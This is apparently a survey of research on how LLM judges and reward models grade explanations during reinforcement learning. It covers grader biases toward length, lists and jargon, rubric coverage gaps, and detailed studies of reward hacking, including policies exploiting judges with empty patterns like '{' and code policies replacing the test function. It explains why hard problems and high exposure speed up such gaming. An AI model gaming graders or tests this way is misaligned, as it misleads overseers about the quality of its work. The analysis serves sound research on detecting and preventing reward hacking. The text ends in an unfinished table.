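| Judge | Wrong judgments out of 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
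| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

Most of GPT-4.1 mini's errors as a judge were on analyses that named roughly the right type of vulnerability but explained its cause incorrectly. It gave credit for the keywords without checking the reasoning.

An error rate of 15% understates how much harm crediting wrong explanations could do in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B found the real flaw in only 8.6% of vulnerable code. If half the sample was vulnerable code, about 17 analyses deserved credit for finding a flaw. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly gave credit in more than half of its errors, or at least 30 analyses, so it may have credited more wrong explanations than right ones. This is a rough estimate because the paper doesn't break the sample down.

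The two GPT-OSS models made few errors, mostly of the opposite kind, in which they marked an analysis as having missed a flaw that it had explicitly reported. Such errors waste good rollouts, but they don't train a policy to imitate bad explanations. Li and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because the smaller model sometimes produced repetitive or unstable output.

A judge can also check the reasons correctly and still miss a serious fault. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied 141,750 explanations of denied requests under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing and student aid. In one case, a family is ineligible for public housing because its assets exceed the limit and because it owns a suitable home. The model's explanation mentions only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be denied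 again.

When asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, LLM judges approved nearly every explanation. Their verdicts were almost useless for identifying which explanations would help an applicant facing several independent grounds for denial. A strong judge could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A developer could therefore fix this fault by rewriting the judge's instructions, without training a better judge.

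### Marking down explanations that name the stereotype

A rewritten prompt is not an option for a reward model, a trained scoring model that usually learns from people's preferences between chatbot answers. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, tested whether two general reward models, ArmoRM and URM, could grade explanations of offensive posts. They used 30,899 posts from a corpus whose annotators had recorded whether each post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Four language models each wrote three explanations per post, for a total of 370,788:

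- For tier 1, the model saw only the post.
- For tier 2, it also saw whether the annotators considered the post offensive.
- For tier 3, it also saw the targeted group and the stereotype.

The researchers expected more information to produce explanations with higher "explanatory fidelity", meaning that they accurately identify what is offensive and why. The term does not refer to whether an explanation shows what produced a label. The table gives the share of comparisons on offensive posts in which the explanation with more context was rated higher. HARM is the researchers' own reward model.

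| Grader | Tier 2 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55% | 34% | 28% |
| URM | 50% | 25% | 23% |
| HARM | 64% | 87% | 81% |
| Human annotators | 48% | 60% | 59% |

Both general models usually gave tier 3 the lowest marks. Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches reward models to prefer inoffensive language. To test this, they rewrote some tier 3 explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes, and ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average. For a post joking that a computer painted black had stopped working, an explanation that spelled out the stereotype about Black people scored 0.0015, while one that mentioned only "racial stereotypes" scored 0.0295. Training a policy with this reward could teach it to avoid saying what is wrong with a post.

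HARM corrects this by reusing ArmoRM's 19 separate scores for qualities such as coherence, truthfulness and safety, and learning new weights for them. It has one set of weights for offensive posts and another for inoffensive ones, and learns how to mix the two. Training uses pairs of explanations and this formula:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If explanation A scores two points higher than explanation B, the probability that A is preferred is 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to give the explanation from the preferred tier a higher probability. Accuracy across offensive and inoffensive posts rose from 52.4% with ArmoRM to 80.4% with HARM.

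This accuracy measures agreement with the researchers' ranking of the tiers, which people only partly share. When annotators checked 200 posts, they preferred tier 3 to tier 1 for 60% of the offensive ones. If that sample is representative, HARM must disagree with people on at least 27% of offensive posts, because it prefers tier 3 on 87%, and ArmoRM must disagree on at least 26%. We can't tell from these figures which model matches people better on individual posts.

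HARM can also score a confused explanation above an accurate one. One explanation of a racist joke about why paracetamol tablets are white was that the joke implied people of African descent are white. HARM gave this explanation 31.1 and gave 28.0 to one that identified the actual stereotype. Vecchi and colleagues used HARM only to score finished explanations, so its effect as a training reward is unknown. Training with HARM might teach a policy to allege stereotypes whether or not a post contains them.

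### Right verdict, wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better response for poor reasons, and accuracy doesn't reveal this. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore evaluates judges' reasons as well as their choices. Its data come from general conversation, programming, science and multilingual tasks, not classification. Human experts had compared pairs of responses and written down why they preferred one. GPT-5 split these comments into short, specific points, and the researchers kept 1,000 examples with three to seven points each.

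The judge under test lists five reasons before its verdict. Another language model matches them to the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. The result is called rationale consistency:

rationale consistency = total match score ÷ number of human points, averaged over all examples

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts made four points, including that response A left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini's matched none. In its reasons, o3-mini praised response B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters in either response.

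Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

The researchers then trained judges with GRPO, using either a reward for the verdict alone or this combined reward:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 or 0 and multiplies the rationale score, so a judge whose verdict scores 0 gets no credit for its reasons. The rationale score is higher when the judge lists the reasons that match human points first. For each match, it takes the share of reasons listed up to that point that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points, matches in first and third place earn (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place earn (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.16. Unmatched reasons at the end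 of the list don't lower the score, so a judge could safely add doubtful ones there.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding judges only for their verdicts made their rationales worse, although in training they learned to pick winners about as well as judges rewarded for both verdict and rationale. The combined reward also improved accuracy on harder tests such as JudgeBench, which covers difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. There, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% with the verdict reward and 79.1% with the combined reward, while a larger judge scored 75.7% and 82.0%. Rewarding only the rationale failed because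 the judge's verdicts stopped agreeing with its rationales.

The judge that gave better reasons was also more useful for training another model. Wang and colleagues used each version of the larger judge to provide the reward. The model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The judge's rationale consistency improved much less on creative writing, which its training data didn't cover, so a judge for hate speech or vulnerabilities would probably need expert reasons from its own field.

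### From a fixed sample to training

Most of these tests use a fixed collection of explanations. In training, the collection changes, and it changes towards whatever the grader accepts.

Suppose 4% of a policy's rollouts contain a good explanation and 1% contain a bad one of a kind that the grader always accepts. The grader also accepts the good ones and correctly rejects the other 95%, so it is right 99% of the time. But both kinds earn the same reward. If training makes them more common in the same proportion until no other rollouts are left, one rollout in five will be bad. The grader's error rate will have risen from 1% to 20%, although the grader hasn't changed. On a post that the policy can't explain properly, only the bad kind would earn a reward, and the error rate could reach 100%.

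Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the gap between what a judge accepts and what is right:

share accepted − share correct = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share correct × false-negative rate)

The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. Training can widen the gap by raising the false-positive rate, especially when the policy is often wrong. In Zhou's experiments on school mathematics, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy stayed near 20%. Wang (2026) also used school mathematics in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. The rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86 with one judge and from 0.16 to 0.47 with a more accurate one, without a matching gain in the policy's accuracy.

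Agreement measured across many inputs can also overstate how useful a grader is for GRPO, which compares only rollouts for the same input. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which GRPO doesn't use. The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs.

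*EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a reward on the responses that appear during training. VULPO's audit used analyses from the model before training, so its figure of one error in 400 doesn't cover any new kinds of analysis that the policy learned to write. (A second judge did give the trained model almost the same score.)

Judges don't always get worse during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded whether each of 25,600 answers in a training run was correct, without showing this to the judge. The judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the true accuracy as the policy changed, with an average gap of 0.074. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's accuracy. The researchers could check this throughout training because every question had an answer key, which most explanations lack.

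## How do length, format and style raise the score without better reasoning?

A policy can raise its score without reasoning better by writing more, using the expected headings, sounding more expert, or mentioning everything on the grader's list. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from chat, mathematics and medical questions, and only a small part comes from classifiers.

### An invented example

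Here are two invented explanations for the post "immigrants are parasites". Both come with the correct label.

- Sound: "The post calls immigrants 'parasites'. This treats people as less than human because of their national origin, which the rule on dehumanising comparisons forbids. Nothing suggests that the author is quoting someone else."
- Padded: "I have carefully checked this post against every part of the policy. Offending words: 'parasites'. Target: immigrants. Rule: dehumanising comparisons. Context: no sign of quotation. Harm: the post calls for violence and could increase hostility towards immigrants. Having reviewed all the evidence, I can confirm with confidence that this is a clear and severe violation."

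Suppose a simple rubric gives one point for each of five criteria.

| Criterion | Sound | Padded, careful grader | Padded, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the offending words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifies the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the rule and explains why the words break it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Considers whether the author is quoting someone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions harm that the post could cause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
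| Total | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The padded version names the rule without explaining why the word breaks it. It also falsely claims that the post calls for violence. A careful grader withholds the third point, but the two versions still tie. The padded one earns a point for mentioning harm, and the rubric doesn't penalize false claims. A lenient grader supplies the missing explanation itself and prefers the padded version.

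### Length

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trace the preference for length to human raters, who find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The preferred answers in the graders' training data therefore tend to be longer, and a grader trained on that data learns to treat length as quality.

In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones but tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

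A long answer may also be better, so these patterns alone don't prove that a grader is biased. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested for bias more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), using 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it wordier, then rewrite the result to remove the extra words. The two rewrites differed mainly in length.

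Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three LLM judges. They report that these graders chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a grader with no preference. Across the five features tested this way, the graders disagreed with the majority of human raters on an average of 39.4% of pairs. Length was one of the two features with the most disagreement for the LLM judges.

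The bias also affects models that grade reasoning one step at a time. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which such models gave longer steps higher scores even though the logic was the same. A grader of reasoning traces could therefore reward a classifier for writing longer steps.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, measured how length changes during training. They trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat, and compared several rewards. These included a score from GPT-5 as a judge, measures that people had chosen for each task, such as an exact match with the correct number, and their own system, RLAR, which picks or writes a suitable grader for each question.

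The paper reports that training with the GPT-5 judge produced outputs about 30% longer than training with the other two rewards, which rely partly on fixed rules. Its detailed figures show a larger gap.

| Reward | Average output length, Llama-3.1-8B | Average output length, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |
| Measures chosen by people | 77 | 693 |

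With the GPT-5 judge, outputs were 43% and 48% longer than with RLAR, and more than twice as long as with the measures people chose. The 30% figure is closer to the increase over the untrained models, which was 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen.

Some of the extra length may have been useful. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 32% to 92% with the GPT-5 judge. Llama improved on GSM8K and on one of the two programming tests, but got worse on the other programming test and on Hendrycks-MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. In chat, GPT-5 also graded the final answers, so any bias it has toward long answers would have raised the final scores too.

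Feng and colleagues also trained Llama with four smaller scoring models, and all four made its outputs shorter than before training. Not every learned grader favours length, so developers need to measure the effect for the grader they use.

Whether responses grow or shrink also depends on what the reward covers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards for a model that reasons about sound. When only the outcome was rewarded, responses shrank almost to nothing, much like the length collapse in Meta's moderation models. With a rubric and no length penalty, they kept growing.

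### A target word count

A developer can instead reward a particular length, as in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. The length term for the meme classifier's explanations depends only on how far the text is from 100 words. Any 100-word text scores 1, whether it is a careful argument or one sentence repeated. A text of 60 or 140 words scores about 0.14. The sound explanation above has 33 words and would score less than 0.01.

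The same classifier also earns a reward for METEOR similarity to a reference explanation. This does little to discourage filler, because METEOR gives most of its weight to recall. Suppose an explanation and its reference both have 60 words, and 30 words match. Precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is METEOR's combined score, Fmean. If the model adds 40 words of filler that match nothing, precision drops to 0.3, but Fmean drops only to 0.47.

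| Part of the reward | 60 words | The same text with 40 words of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Length (weight 0.08) | 0.011 | 0.080 |
| Similarity (weight 0.12) | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Sum | 0.071 | 0.136 |

The filler nearly doubles this part of the reward. (The calculation leaves out METEOR's penalty for broken word order, which would lower both similarity scores by the same proportion.)

When an explanation needs 140 words, the length term instead rewards the model for shortening it. The model gains 0.069 from this term by cutting 40 words, whether it cuts repetition or the reason for the label. The METEOR term discourages cutting the reason only if the lost words match the reference.

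The separate reward term for the reasoning trace has the same weakness. It reaches its maximum once the trace is 150 words long, so 150 words of repetition score as high as 150 words of analysis.

### Format

Developers reward format because software has to find the label in the output. The format reward that Liu and colleagues used at Meta checks that the output has the expected structure, such as the right tags, but doesn't check what the model writes inside it. A trace of step headings with a few empty phrases under each would pass.

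In the meme classifier, valid format earns as much as a correct label, but this didn't stop the reasoning traces from shrinking.

Headings and lists can also influence a grader that has no instructions about format. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, graders preferred a version with a list over one in ordinary prose 89.5% of the time. Much of this preference comes from people. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about lists in only about 15% of cases, less than for any other feature.

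A grader that favours lists is mostly copying a real human preference. But a list can leave out how the points in an explanation are connected. The padded explanation puts "parasites" and "dehumanising comparisons" under headings, and the reader has to work out why one falls under the other.

A grader can also overlook a required format. Two of the mathematics datasets in the RLAR experiments required different marks before the final answer. With three of the scoring models as the reward, Qwen learned to use one dataset's mark for both. Its score on GSM8K fell from 32% to 0%, while its score on the other dataset rose. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The GSM8K answers scored zero because they no longer had the required mark, so the score doesn't show that the arithmetic was wrong. The scoring models evidently rewarded these answers enough for the habit to spread.

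### Style

Technical language can make an explanation look expert. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a bias among LLM judges towards cited authorities, numbers and complex terms, even when the details are wrong. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to invent such details.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of jargon using pairs of answers of about the same length, one plain and one with more jargon. In one pair, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the other refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. In the models' training data, people chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time. The models may have come to rely on jargon so heavily because technical terms often accompany real knowledge.

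The reward models did equally badly with vague answers, which make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A moderation model could exploit this by writing that a post "may harm vulnerable groups and undermine respectful discussion", which is true of many posts and gives little information about the one being judged.

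Averaged across all five features, the strength of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model preferred exaggerated versions that people slightly disliked.

Two classification studies also provide some evidence. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, it gave credit for keywords. In the other study, general reward models gave low marks to explanations that named a stereotype. Both studies tested graders on finished explanations, so they show what a policy could exploit but not whether a policy learned to exploit it during training.

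There is less evidence that a confident tone raises the score. *compar:IA* warns that confident answers may win votes over cautious ones of similar quality, but it doesn't measure the effect.

A model can also claim to have checked its work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of instruction following in which models fooled rubric graders by writing long evaluations of their own answers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models may also produce repetitive thoughts and useless rounds of self-correction that look like careful thinking. Neither example comes from classification, but the tactic would transfer easily because a grader that sees only the text can't tell whether the model checked every part of a policy.

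### Coverage and grader errors

A rubric is meant to make grading depend less on general impressions, but it also gives the policy a list of things to mention. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the effects of training a model on such lists, using open questions in medicine and science rather than classification tasks.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A grader decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was

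reward = weight of the criteria credited ÷ total weight of the criteria

Each subject had two training runs, one graded by GPT-4o mini and the other by GPT-OSS-120B, the model that VULPO uses as its judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

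Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader newly credited. They calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel judged unmet. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical figure also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

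The model trained with the weaker grader improved only for a while. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

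Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The moderation examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | What it could look like in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The explanation names the rule but doesn't say why the post breaks it |
| Crediting something that the answer only implies | 34.6% | The explanation never identifies the target, but the grader infers it from the post |
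| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The explanation cites a rule on insults instead of the one on dehumanising comparisons |

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was treating one half of a two-part requirement as enough, as the lenient grader does in the invented example. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but about one seventh as many as GPT-4o mini.

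The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to measure how well the graders agreed with medical and science experts. The panel members scored between 79% and 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80%. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the estimates cautious, but some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. The rise with GPT-4o mini is more convincing, because that grader agreed less with the experts and the later fall on HealthBench supports the same conclusion.

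### Coverage and incomplete rubrics

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

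The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, probably because the rubrics mainly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

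During training, the answers changed in line with these weights. The share of "contain something" criteria that they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that longer answers met more of the "contain something" criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to correctness and avoidance. Answers that met more of the "contain something" criteria also made more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This suggests longer answers contained more mistakes mainly because they made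 more claims. The panel's scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer with three times as many claims can lose marks even if each claim is as reliable as before.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar result. Training with a rubric reward raised a model's score on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6 and made its reasoning and answers much longer. Its failure rate on criteria that prohibit invented content rose by about 2%.

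The panel's comparison without the rubric wasn't completely neutral, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges who cared more about coverage might have preferred the trained model more often. No doctors made this comparison, and each training setup had only one run. Still, all three judges found the same pattern, and a drop of nearly three points in conciseness is large on a seven-point scale.

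Quality fell less when the training grader was stronger. In medicine, overall quality as scored by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o mini and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of these runs, GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answer only 37.6% of the time.

Nobody has repeated this experiment with a classifier's explanations. These explanations are usually shorter than medical answers, which leaves less room for extra claims, but their rubrics can have the same gap. VULPO's checklist, for example, doesn't penalize false claims about unrelated flaws. Meta's rubric is stricter in at least one respect, because it scores whether the trace compares two profile pictures correctly, not just whether it mentions them.

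In the invented example, a developer could add a sixth criterion worth one point, for making no false claims about the post. A careful grader would give the sound explanation 5 and the padded one 4. The lenient grader would give both 5, even if it withheld the new point for the false claim about violence, because it would still credit the padded version for an explanation it doesn't contain.

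## What decides which weakness a model exploits, and how soon?

A policy can exploit a judge's weakness only if it writes something that triggers it. If a judge accepts blank answers as correct, for example, that flaw does no harm in training as long as the policy never leaves an answer blank. Which weakness a policy exploits therefore depends on its own habits as well as the judge's mistakes. The timing also depends on how hard the training questions are and how good the judge is. The evidence comes from experiments in mathematics, programming, health questions and general writing. None of them trained a classifier to explain its labels.

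### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as the share of responses in which the policy writes it, multiplied by the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern in that step.

Suppose each step has 256 responses, 2% of them contain only a claim to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of those:

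256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1

These empty claims earn about three rewards per step. If the judge accepts 90% of fake system messages, but the policy writes one in only 0.5% of responses, fake messages earn about 1.2 rewards per step. The policy should therefore exploit the empty claims first, even though the judge is worse at catching fake messages.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. Their judges compare the policy's answer with the correct one, yet some accept a response that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.

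Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore used supervised fine-tuning to teach the policy to write them. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another. Together the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.

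Lyu and colleagues then ran GRPO 36 times with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. They also ran six experiments with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would give different predictions.

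| Basis of the prediction | Correct in the 12 main runs with exploitation | Correct in the 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy wrote the pattern | 2 | 4 |

In one two-pattern run, the policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of responses and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Exposure was 4.3 per step for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:", and the policy exploited "{" first.

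The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

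The false-positive rate still helped distinguish exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time. With exposure, the figure was 97%.

The experiment shows what happens once a policy has a bad habit, but because the researchers planted the habits, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. Three control runs paired the most easily fooled judge with a policy that had no planted patterns, and none showed exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers also looked only for patterns they already knew.

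### When the policy switches to another weakness

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up with. Four runs were designed so that exposure and the false-positive rate favored different patterns. In three of them, the second planted pattern, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the first by the end of training.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, which explains the change. When most responses in a group are ordinary attempts at a hard problem, few earn a reward, so a pattern that the judge accepts 69% of the time beats the average. Once nearly every response uses that pattern, the average acceptance rate is also about 69%, so it no longer gives an advantage. A pattern accepted 86% of the time still beats the average, as long as the policy still produces it.

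Blocking one pattern can have a similar effect. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues made the reward automatically reject a chosen pattern, and the policy exploited another one every time. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

### Why hard questions make gaming more likely

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, some patterns had an exposure of up to 9.4 rewards per step but still didn't spread.

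The size of the advantage is part of the reason. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has this advantage:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q))

This version of GRPO divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation. If the judge accepts one response in eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and the advantage is about 0.5. On a hard problem, seven honest attempts may fail while "{" earns the only reward, so training reinforces "{" strongly.

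The judge also rejects some attempts to fool it, and those rejections count against the pattern. Suppose it accepts a pattern 60% of the time. Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 21% of all responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. The pattern's average advantage is then roughly:

- on hard problems, (0.60 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.21 × 0.79) ≈ +0.96
- on easy problems, (0.60 − 0.64) ÷ √(0.64 × 0.36) ≈ −0.08

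On easy problems, the pattern does slightly worse than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. A score that combines this average advantage with how often the policy writes the pattern separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in VULPO, would reduce the difference but not remove it. An accepted response would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones. The mix of two problem sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

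In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar effect in programming without planting anything. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, could earn the reward by solving a problem or by replacing the function that tests the solution. When it could initially solve 20% of the training problems, it learned to replace the tests in every run. When it could initially solve 49%, it learned to do so in 60% of runs, about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs with easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay the gaming.

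The gap between the share of answers that a judge accepts and the share that are correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong. Zhou trained a model on its own judgments of school mathematics answers and compared the gap with this limit. When the model had to answer with little reasoning, it was right 21% of the time before training, and the gap reached 74 points out of a possible 79. When it could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. The limit depends on how hard the questions are for the model being trained, not how hard they look to a person.

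### What determines the timing

Exposure also helps to predict when exploitation starts. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues found that the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure:

starting step ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03

At an exposure of 3.1 rewards per step, the formula predicts that exploitation will begin at about step 88, and doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. The lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a pattern was 1.92 rewards per step. These numbers may not hold elsewhere, since even in the study's own two-pattern runs, exploitation began 27–38% sooner than the formula predicted.

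The number of responses sampled per question can also affect how soon a model exploits a weakness. If a policy games the reward in 0.5% of its responses to a question, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of including at least one such response, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs in programming and found that sampling more responses per problem could make gaming start earlier. Larger groups improved Meta's moderation models up to a point, so a developer may have to weigh better performance against earlier gaming.

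Deng and colleagues defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half the responses exploited a loophole. How often the policy exploited it before training was not enough to predict the onset. A policy that did so more often at the start could reach the onset later, and the learning rate and the order of the problems also affected the timing. Gaming began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped late in training, when few correct solutions competed with the loophole. Four orders that the researchers designed and selected with a simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average, compared with four standard orders.

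Frequency alone can mislead. In one of their settings, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the problem. Most of the programs that did this were ordinary mistaken solutions. Far fewer listed the expected outputs for the examples, but those came to dominate training, probably because listing the outputs works on any problem, while a mistaken solution passes only by luck.

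A model can also come to exploit a weakness because the feature the grader favours often appears in good work. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in an LLM judge, gaming began between step 68 and step 478. They compared these times with an odds ratio, the odds that a good response has the favoured feature divided by the odds that a poor response has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. The table shows the three biases that led to gaming in instruction following.

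| What the judge favoured | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
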